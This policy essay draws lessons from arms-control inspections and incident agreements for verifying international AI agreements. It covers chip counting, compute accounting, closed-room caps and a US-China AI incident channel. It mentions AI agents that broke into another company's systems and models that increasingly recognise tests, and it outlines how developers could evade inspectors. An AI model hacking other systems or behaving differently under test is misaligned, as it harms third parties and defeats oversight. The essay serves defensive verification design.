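In February 1994 a Russian team visited two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One, at Vigo in Indiana, had been equipped to produce anthrax at the end of the Second World War and had since fallen into ruin. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would open either site. Kelly judged that the visits were unlikely to harm the company, but they alarmed the whole American drug industry. A month later the Russians visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which had a team of government advisers to help it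 and handled the Russian requests comfortably.

The process stalled soon afterwards. Russia never let the visitors into its military biological sites, and it told them far less about its past programme than they had expected. The Russian foreign minister wrote to Washington in April 1996 but received no reply.

Fear for commercial secrets explains Pfizer's resistance, but it was not the main reason the visits stopped. Russia had inherited a real violation. Even the restricted visits found test chambers for spraying germs and large-scale production lines in hardened buildings, dating from after 1975. Russia may also have had legitimate military secrets to protect, but the visitors could not tell whether it feared spying or being caught. Western governments also had other business with Moscow, much of it more likely to succeed.

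Kelly thought reciprocity drew attention away from Russia and let Moscow answer accusations with accusations, but also kept the process going. Soviet officials could more easily persuade their own laboratories to admit foreigners when the foreigners had to open their laboratories too.

Better site boundaries would have helped. Some of the Russian plants shared their grounds with other organisations that the visitors also suspected. Because the parties ended up defining a site by its legal owner, the visitors could not go next door unless they gave up one of their other visits. Drawing the boundary on a map around everything inside one fence would have let one visit cover all of them. AI inspectors would need such a rule too, since several companies may rent halls in the same data centre.

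The Americans could also have prepared their companies as the British did, with government advisers and an agreed list of what to cover. That would probably have prevented the row over Pfizer, but it would not have made Russia open its military laboratories.

### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would add a system for checking compliance. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Kelly says one cause was the angry reaction of Pfizer, and later of the industry's trade association, to Russian visits to two company sites seven years earlier.

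Governments had secrets to protect too. In September 2001 the New York Times reported on American biodefence research (work on protection against germ weapons) that came close to the convention's limits. *Continued Turbulence over BWC Verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that diplomats said the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations. Inspectors would probably have had questions about it.

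American officials also complained that such systems would catch too little. In January 2002 John Bolton, an under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference that the United States would oppose "flawed diplomatic arrangements" that didn't deal effectively with the problem. Inspectors can see too much and still find too little, and in that case no level of access both protects companies' secrets and catches violations. A fermenter can make vaccine one month and a weapon the next, so a visit can expose a company's methods without showing what the company made before the inspectors came.

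Still, the trade-off can't explain everything the United States did. In November 2001 it proposed follow-up meetings between the convention's review conferences, but by September 2002 it opposed even those, although meetings of diplomats wouldn't reveal drug formulas. Daley also cites disputes over export controls as a cause.

Rehearsed visits under managed access might have reassured the drug companies. Biodefence laboratories would still have been difficult to verify, because a scientist studying how to stop a weapon may need to make a little of it. A narrower system could have left laboratories alone and investigated only suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks. The United States offered some investigation procedures after it rejected the protocol. Rissanen considered them inadequate because they did not cover facilities and gave the suspected state control over the area under investigation.

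Vaynman and Volpe similarly recommend regulating what states do with technologies in the dead zone instead of what they possess. They concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

### Iraq and the presidential sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to check this with the IAEA. The inspectors had the right to go anywhere. But late in 1997 Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, that eight presidential complexes would be "absolutely off-limits". The complexes contained more than 1,000 buildings, according to the Inter Press Service. During the dispute, the United States built up more than 25,000 troops in the Gulf.

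The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum with Aziz on 23 February 1998. Annan (1998), in *Letter Dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, reproduces it. It names the eight sites, fixes their perimeters by a UN survey, and opens them to inspectors on special terms. Everywhere else the old rules still applied. Annan (1998), in *Letter Dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*, then set out the terms:

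- The heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decide whether and when to enter a site, and how much warning Iraq gets.
- At least two senior diplomats go with each team. They watch whether everyone keeps to the rules and may report what they see.
- Iraq's representative can comment before the team enters a particular building, but the team decides.

The Washington Institute, an American think tank, complained that adding diplomats was a big concession. It looks fairly small under the March rules, because Iraq let inspectors into a zone it had closed to them, and the diplomats who came as extra witnesses had no power to stop an inspection.

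But the diplomatic witnesses did nothing to address Iraq's main fear, that inspectors would spy for governments seeking to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Iraqis do so throughout these years. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The diplomats could watch how inspectors behaved in the palaces, but not what they later told an intelligence agency. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and press reports of the intelligence links appeared within weeks.

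Iraq's weapons secrets overlapped unusually heavily with the secrets that kept Saddam safe. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him, so inspectors investigating the concealment had to question his protectors. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved this office, the palaces or similar places. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

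Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American leaders mostly took its obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no stockpile.

Fear of spying therefore did more damage in Iraq than in the other three cases, but it was not the only cause. Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme for years, until a defector exposed it, so the inspectors had good reason to doubt its word. Iraq also had little to gain by cooperating, since the memorandum promised only that Annan would bring the matter of sanctions to the Security Council's attention. In terms of the second inequality, Washington put a low value on keeping the agreement (D) and a high value on what it might learn, so even modest access was dangerous for Saddam.

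Some scholars argue that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, proved this at modest cost. The group's work shows that a thorough search could succeed. But it worked under military occupation, after Saddam's government had fallen, so its success doesn't show that he could have survived such a search while in power.

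An agreement to limit access would have needed rules for the inspectors as well as for the palaces. The UN could have employed the inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, kept control of their notes and recordings, and excluded citizens of countries that were trying to remove Saddam. The inspectors could have chosen palace rooms at random, and Iraq could have covered alarms and guard posts.

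Inspectors looking for hidden weapons need tips, and the best tips come from national intelligence agencies. Kelly, who later advised UNSCOM, found that the visits to Russia depended on intelligence agencies too. An agency that supplies information may expect some in return. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate as one way around the trade-off, but it works only if each side trusts it both to report violations and to keep the other side's spies out.

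## How have rivals kept incidents from escalating?

Even when both governments want access to continue, observers and the people they watch get into accidents and quarrels. In 1962 General Clarke asked Marshal Koniev for rules on how guards should treat mission members, but didn't get them. Ten years later the American and Soviet navies agreed on similar rules for the high seas, where their ships constantly followed each other.

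### Rules for ships that follow each other

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships were bumping each other, and aircraft were making threatening passes. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, during one of several close passes of the carrier USS Essex (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* records that naval staff then needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement.

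The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 doesn't limit either fleet's size or weapons. It covers how crews behave and what happens after they misbehave:

- Conduct: ships keep clear of each other's formations and don't hinder a carrier that is launching aircraft. They may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up another ship's bridge. Pilots may not make mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships.
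- Signals: ships in sight of each other use agreed international signals when they manoeuvre, and exercising ships signal when submarines are below.
- Warning: each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Complaints: information about incidents goes through naval attachés, the officers whom each navy posts to its embassy in the other's capital.
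- Review: the two navies meet every year to discuss how the agreement is working. The first meeting led to a protocol in 1973 that banned mock attacks on non-military ships, according to FAS.

The agreement sets no minimum distance. A ship on surveillance must stay far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching. Soviet negotiators wanted a fixed figure, but the Americans refused. A fixed figure would have put a moving exclusion zone around every warship and made close observation harder.

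A captain can't know in advance what counts as "embarrassing", so the navies had to work it out case by case at the annual reviews. That suits ships, which are always moving, but for a building a line on a map is easier to check, as the caps in the test-ban treaty show. The United States also insisted that the agreement leave out encounters between submarines, whose movements both navies kept secret.

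### Did the agreement reduce incidents?

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop over the first decade. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Pedrozo also writes that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe behaviour for forty years, which is hard to reconcile with 40 incidents a year.

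We can't credit the agreement with the whole drop. The two governments signed it at the same Moscow summit as SALT I, when relations were improving and captains may have had orders to behave anyway. They had also started talking because the previous years were so bad, and some improvement tends to follow an unusually bad period.

But the improvement lasted when relations got worse. In October 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and no serious incident occurred between them. By 1985 the thaw was long over, and Lehman was building a bigger fleet to fight the Soviet one, so he had little reason to flatter the Soviets. The agreement probably explains a good share of the improvement, though nobody can say how much of the drop of 60 incidents a year it caused.

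Privacy seems to have helped. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him. Schoette called this "an unheard of event in the history of arms control dialogues", according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The admiral could make the admission and the promise because no journalists were in the room and because the pilot answered to the navy, which had the power to punish him.

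The agreement worked less well when the two sides disagreed about the law. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters and the Soviet government denied it, a legal dispute that good seamanship couldn't settle.

### Commissions that argue in private

Arms control treaties have a slower procedure for disputes about compliance. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions arising from SALT I and the treaty limiting missile defences. Each side sent a commissioner with technical advisers. They met at least twice a year and could publish their proceedings only if both sides agreed. The INF Treaty and the later treaties on long-range missiles had similar commissions.

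One side would describe an activity that worried it, and the other would explain. The experts then looked for a change that would remove the doubt without either side having to admit wrongdoing. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviets complained that shelters over American missile silos could hide work from satellites, and the Americans later made the shelters smaller. The Americans asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be used in forbidden missile-defence tests, and the activity soon stopped. The experts who spent five days at Votkinsk in 1990 settled the dispute over the missile scanner in much the same way.

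A private commission also makes it easier for a party that is cheating to stall. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location and direction broke the missile-defence treaty. Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. The six-year delay was tolerable because the radar was still unfinished and couldn't have protected the country by itself. An AI developer could complete several generations of models in that time, so a commission on AI would need deadlines after which a party may take the dispute to its political leaders.

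### Why the American and Chinese navies did worse

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It set up meetings about safety at sea but, unlike the Soviet agreement, did not include detailed rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot was lost. The American crew made an emergency landing, and China held them for 11 days until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two countries discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement five months later, at a special meeting in Guam.

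Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who advised on the 1998 US-China agreement, thinks that copying the earlier US-Soviet agreement would not have helped. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to sail anywhere on the high seas. China objects to military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing and seabed resources. The United States considers such surveillance lawful. Rules for following a ship safely are of limited use to China when it objects to the ship's presence.

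Pedrozo's other main objection is that a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind China's civilian agencies, which carried out most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009 two cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the USNS Impeccable was towing and then stopped in its path. He also argues that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and perhaps its budget. That seems a weaker reason, since the United States had accepted the same drawback with the Soviet navy and got fewer collisions in return.

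The American and Chinese militaries agreed on rules for encounters in 2014 and 2015. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China also suspended the two militaries' maritime consultations in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they resumed only in April 2024. This suggests that rules do little to prevent risky encounters if one side suspends the meetings about them when it is angry.

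### The AI channel of 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls them a mismatch, because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American delegates as generalists too, and says this is the main reason the talks did not continue after the change of president.

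A new attempt began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent presented this as a means of communication rather than a treaty, and the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. Leaving out the controls, which China has long wanted to reopen, made the channel harder to use as leverage but also gave Beijing less reason to care about the channel.

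Within a week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel "for AI incidents". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement did not use it. Neither quoted sentence defines an incident, and that omission matters more than the difference in names, which is probably unimportant.

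On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The disputes over chips remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The day after the meeting, Bessent announced the agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

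Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government seems to have explained this by early December, and no alert through the channel is publicly known.

### What should a notification contain?

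The most detailed proposal is Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. It could result from a malfunction, misuse, a compromised system or unexpected behaviour. A model that slowly gets worse would not count. Examples include an autonomous system malfunctioning, a terrorist group stealing model weights, or a hijacked AI system attacking power grids in several countries.

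Notices would be voluntary and contain only technical facts. The two sides would not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy, and would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. They would need a shared template for notices, and would send routine messages between emergencies to keep staff in practice. Existing lines are too slow for this. The telephone link between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, and calls to Beijing on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the Hainan collision.

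Karson and Koh don't list the template's fields, but the purpose of a notice suggests most of them: when the incident began, whether the system is still running, which networks it has reached, what the sender has done to stop it, and how the recipient can protect itself. The advice on protection is especially valuable because a government planning an attack could send a false notice as cover.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents in one country start attacking hospitals in the other, and that the victims think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. After an accident, the first government sends a notice 80 per cent of the time. After a deliberate attack, it sends a false one 40 per cent of the time. A notice then lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate only from 50 to 33 per cent:

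0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3

If the notice must include whatever the victims need to stop the agents, an attacker would rarely send one. Assuming an attacker would do so 5 per cent of the time, a notice lowers the chance that the incident was deliberate to about 6 per cent. But this information can be sensitive, because it may reveal a software flaw that the sender wanted to keep for itself.

With the same numbers, the chance that the attack was deliberate rises to about 83 per cent if no notice comes. But the would-be sender may not know about the attack, just as OpenAI did not know for days that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Karson and Koh concede that incident reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped, and argue that waiting for it to mature would take too long. They are probably right, but until it matures, recipients should be careful about what they infer from silence.

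### How well does the naval model fit?

The naval agreement is attractive because neither side had to reduce its forces or open a base, and specialists could agree on the text in weeks. Both governments also have a reason to want an AI version. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told ThePrint that both sides want to be sure they can manage a cross-border crisis.

At sea, though, the naval agreement worked without inspectors because both crews usually saw the collision and could photograph each other's ships. AI developers have no equivalent. When an AI system does damage abroad, the victim may see only traffic from rented computers in a third country. If it does damage inside its developer's own laboratory, the other side sees nothing.

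An admiral could discipline a pilot after a complaint, but an official who receives a complaint about an AI model may have neither the expertise to judge it nor the authority to act on it, because private companies build most advanced models. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in both the United States and China. The American body with the most experience in testing advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depends on voluntary arrangements with companies and can't block a release. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of such models.

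Karson and Koh would pair diplomats with technical agencies: the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and China's foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, its main AI regulator. They prefer civilian hosts because political disputes interrupt military channels more easily. The evidence for this is mixed, since the hotline that went unanswered in 2001 linked the two countries' leaders rather than their militaries. The Soviet case also counts against their preference. American and Soviet naval officers kept talking through some of the worst years of the Cold War, probably because their own crews were at risk. In AI, the people closest to that position are the companies' security teams, which neither government's announcement mentions.

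### What the channel can't do, and why inspectors would need one

A working communication channel could keep an accident from looking like an attack, and both countries could receive warnings about stolen model weights through it. But developers may hide accidents that reveal how capable their models are. A channel also couldn't show whether a developer had kept a promise to limit its training compute, because checking promises takes inspectors or instruments.

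Inspectors would also cause incidents. A guard might detain one at a door, a host might find a copied file on an inspector's laptop, or an inspector's test might crash a system that customers rely on. In East Germany, 2 per cent of American tours led to an incident. At that rate, 200 visits a year to data centres would produce four. After the Nicholson killing, the two commanders took nearly three weeks to meet. If a host suspended all visits for that long after each incident and the other side reciprocated, both would lose access to each other's data centres for nearly a quarter of the year.

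An incident channel would let the two sides deal with a detained inspector or a copied file within hours while other visits continue, and leave the question of fault to a commission. Inspectors could also make incident notices more believable. If a government reports that it has shut down a malfunctioning system, an inspector already at the data centre can check whether the machines are off.

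## What would inspectors check at an AI developer, and what would stay off limits?

Most proposed AI agreements limit what AI chips compute, and inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by looking at the racks. They would have to break a promise into claims they can check one at a time.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer a systematic way to do this. Each party first declares, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips it has and what it uses them for. It can then cheat in four ways:

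- describe a declared use falsely, for instance by reporting a different model from the one it trained
- describe a use honestly, although it breaks the rules, and hope that nobody notices
- leave out something it did on chips that it declared
- use chips that it never declared

A developer that wants to cheat needs only one method to work, and will choose the one inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false descriptions but only 20 per cent of undeclared chips, a sensible cheat would use undeclared chips, and the whole system would have only about a 20 per cent chance of catching it.

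The framework covers large-scale work only, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. Within that range, a host could try to prove four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Access needed | Secret beside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The party holds this many AI chips | Serial numbers, delivery records, working chips in the racks | Entry to data halls and storerooms | Total capacity, locations, site layout |
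| No large training run went undeclared | Records that account for nearly all the chips' time | Usage logs and a sample of the jobs | Customers' work, research priorities, efficiency |
| A declared run was what the developer said | Code, data and saved copies of the model, with parts of the run repeated | Use of all three inside a secured computer | Model weights and training methods |
| The model passed agreed tests | Results, and proof that the assessor tested the right model | Ability to run the model | The weights, and the tester's questions |

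### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start counting chips now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for checking that chips exported from the United States are still where they should be. Before the visit, the company hands over an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its delivery records and the names of the escorts. On site, the inspectors pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the inventory.

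Random checks detect missing chips quickly. If 3 per cent of the listed chips have been replaced with dummies, 100 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one dummy, but the inspectors have to recognise it. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to replace servers already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that the equipment runs, look for tampered labels and check the escorts' credentials.

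Inspectors also see only what is there on the day of their visit. Ansari rates inspections of data centres as feasible today, but laborious and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors install security cameras so that no one can remove chips unnoticed between visits.

Most leading developers do not own the chips they use, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. A promise about what a developer "holds" must therefore include what it rents. A count of chips could begin with a few large owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

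It is harder to show that the list is complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a particular company. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100s, the 2022 NVIDIA chips that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity. One program for recognising data centres in these images found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. These findings don't account for owners who try to hide their data centres.

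New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones, and inspectors could follow them from the factory. To rule out hidden rooms at a declared site, inspectors could compare the building with its plans, ideally during construction. Baker and colleagues describe this as an IAEA practice.

A chip count reveals less than the other three checks. It would give a rival possible targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

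### Accounting for the chips' time

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips did, let outsiders check the entries, and then show that too few chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are left unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run.

Suppose an agreement forbids undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If each chip is capable of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 3.2 per cent of the total. To rule out such a run, the developer has to account for about 97 per cent of its chips' time. If the accounting has a 5 per cent margin of error, a forbidden run could go undetected within that margin, just as it could in an exclusion zone.

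A developer can also hide work by understating how efficiently it uses its chips. If it reports that they reach 30 per cent of their top speed when they really reach 40, each declared job takes only three quarters of the time claimed for it, which leaves the other quarter for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume efficiency close to the best anyone achieves in practice, and help honest developers who fall short to reach it. Giving that help would mean passing engineering know-how to a rival.

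To check the register, inspectors may need to learn who the developer's customers are, which research gets the most chips, and how efficiently the developer uses its chips. Power sensors and taps on data traffic could reduce how much inspectors have to read, but they are fitted to known sites. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, does not address undeclared sites.

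### Repeating a run and testing a model

To check a declared training run, an assessor would take the training code, the data and the copies of the model that the developer saved along the way. The assessor would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and see whether they lead to roughly the same results. A developer might be able to fake records of a run that never happened, so the assessor would need further tests to detect this.

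The computer that repeats the run must hold the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small group of machines that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines so that it can trust the result, and the developer controls what information leaves the room. The machines would thus have access to weights and code that stay off limits to people, much as an information barrier had access to a warhead's radiation.

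Researchers disagree about how soon this could work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term because they think more physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is technically plausible, but hosts that fear spying will be the least willing to grant the extra access.

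Testing a finished model requires less knowledge of how the developer made it. The assessor must be able to run the model and confirm that it is the one the developer trained or put into use. The assessor must also keep the test questions secret, because a developer who sees them beforehand can train the model to pass.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe than it may seem. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), nobody can yet put an upper limit on what a model can do, and models are getting better at recognising tests. A developer would be wiser to promise that its model passed certain named tests, which an assessor can confirm, than to promise that the model is safe.

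### Asking the people who work there

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, sort the main ways of checking declarations into six layers:

1. Security features built into AI chips
2. Devices that record data passing between chips
3. Sensors that measure things such as the chips' power use
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
6. The work of national intelligence agencies

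They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup. A determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three layers could start with little preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. Searches of suspicious buildings are only a supplement in this scheme, because inspectors first need a reason to suspect a building.

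Whistleblowers and interviews are promising ways to detect violations because large AI projects have involved many people. Among older models, published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably left out many others who could have noticed a violation, such as builders and maintenance staff.

Baker and colleagues suggest a procedure that would make it safer for employees to speak:

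- The developer regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspecting side secures. Everyone stays equally long, so that a long conversation doesn't give a whistleblower away.
- Employees read the developer's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer. The supervisors from both sides can't see the screen.
- Questions stay within agreed limits. The developer can find out from its staff whether the inspectors pressed them for secrets.

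An employee can help inspectors without knowing about any violation. For example, an engineer might read that a group of chips was used in March to answer customers' questions, but remember running a training job on those chips that month. Inspectors could then investigate the discrepancy. Interviews may also expose people who are trying to hide a violation, because they have to keep their stories consistent with each other.

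Scher would also offer whistleblowers asylum for themselves and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Asylum may matter more than money to someone who reports an authoritarian government to foreigners.

A developer that wants to hide a violation will tell as few people as possible. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 95 per cent if 300 people know, but 18 per cent if only 20 do. The number of people who know may well shrink as AI systems take over research and engineering.

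Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. That seems to overstate the independence of whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work, because a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three. These methods should work better against hidden data centres, which also need electricians, guards and suppliers.

### A closed room and a closed forest

The developer will still want to close some rooms, but a closed room can hide more the longer it stays closed. Its chips add to a training run every hour, and the developer can save a half-finished model and continue later. The owner of the data centre can also replace the racks with much faster ones without enlarging the room. A closed forest in East Germany could hide a tank division, but the division didn't grow over three months, and the forest held about as many tanks one year as the next.

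Suppose the agreement lets the developer close off 5 per cent of the 100,000 chips in the example. That sounds modest, and it is the share that a host may close in a full-size inspection area under the test-ban treaty. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the closed chips could perform

5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

which exceeds the limit of 10^25. To keep hidden work under the limit, the developer could close only about 3,200 chips:

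10^25 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 3,200

A percentage cap would fail as the site grew, because 3 per cent of a million chips is 30,000. A fixed number of chips is better, but it soon goes out of date as chips get faster. NVIDIA gives a speed of 160 × 10^18 operations a second, using 16-bit numbers, for a site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. That is 4 × 10^15 per chip, four times the speed in the example. The developer could then keep only about 800 chips, or 11 racks, off limits. If it kept 5,000 off limits, they could perform 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

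The figure also depends on how precise the arithmetic is. Rubin chips can train with 8-bit numbers at more than four times the 16-bit speed. If they still ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, about 180 chips, which fit into three racks, would reach the limit.

The cap should therefore apply to computing capacity. In this example, the hardware in areas closed to inspectors could have a combined top speed of up to 3.2 × 10^18 operations per second at a stated precision, whichever chips the developer uses. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with numerical limits, two of which already restrict operations per second as well as total training compute.

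Those four proposals would prohibit training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the right size for an exclusion zone depends on the limit. With a limit of 10^27, the entire site of 100,000 older chips could not exceed it in 90 days, so closing a room to inspectors would hardly matter. With a limit of 10^24, the developer could keep only 80 Rubin chips, slightly more than one rack, off limits to inspectors.

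The cap has to apply to the combined total across a party's sites. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres work together as one. If ten sites each closed 3,200 of the older chips to inspectors, those chips could together perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

The length of a closure needs a limit too. If the room in the example stayed closed for a year, the developer could keep only about 800 of the older chips in it. Closing a whole site, even briefly, is riskier. A developer might ask inspectors to stay away for the two weeks before a product release, but 100,000 of the older chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in less than three days.

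Inspectors could check parts of such a cap without entering the room. By NVIDIA's figures, a site needs about 2 megawatts for every 800 Rubin chips, so the power supply limits how many can run in the room. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners at short notice to return particular chips. A host could likewise bring out any chip that inspectors picked from the closed room's chip list. This would show that the chip was there, but not what it had been used for.

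Offices, meeting rooms and laboratories without AI chips could stay closed with little effect on the chip count or the accounting. That would protect many of the plans and unpublished ideas that a developer worries about exposing. It would be reasonable to let the developer close most of its office space but very few of its racks.

A tight cap on closed racks is less useful if the party can hide chips elsewhere. A secret site with 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that satellites reliably find, could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. But cheating in a closed room of a working data centre would be much easier, because the centre already has chips, power, cooling and staff.

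### What chip limits miss

These calculations assume that a party needs a large training run to get a dangerous model. But a party could instead steal or download the weights, or hide a copy of a model it trained before the agreement. Adapting an existing model also takes far less computing than training a new one. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would limit such further training to 10^23 FLOP. About eight Rubin chips could reach that in 90 days, so under that limit a host could hardly keep even one rack closed to inspectors.

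Research can also need very little computing. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and it found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers working in secret would eventually want more chips. If they tried to use declared chips, inspectors reviewing the training code run on them might notice an unfamiliar method.

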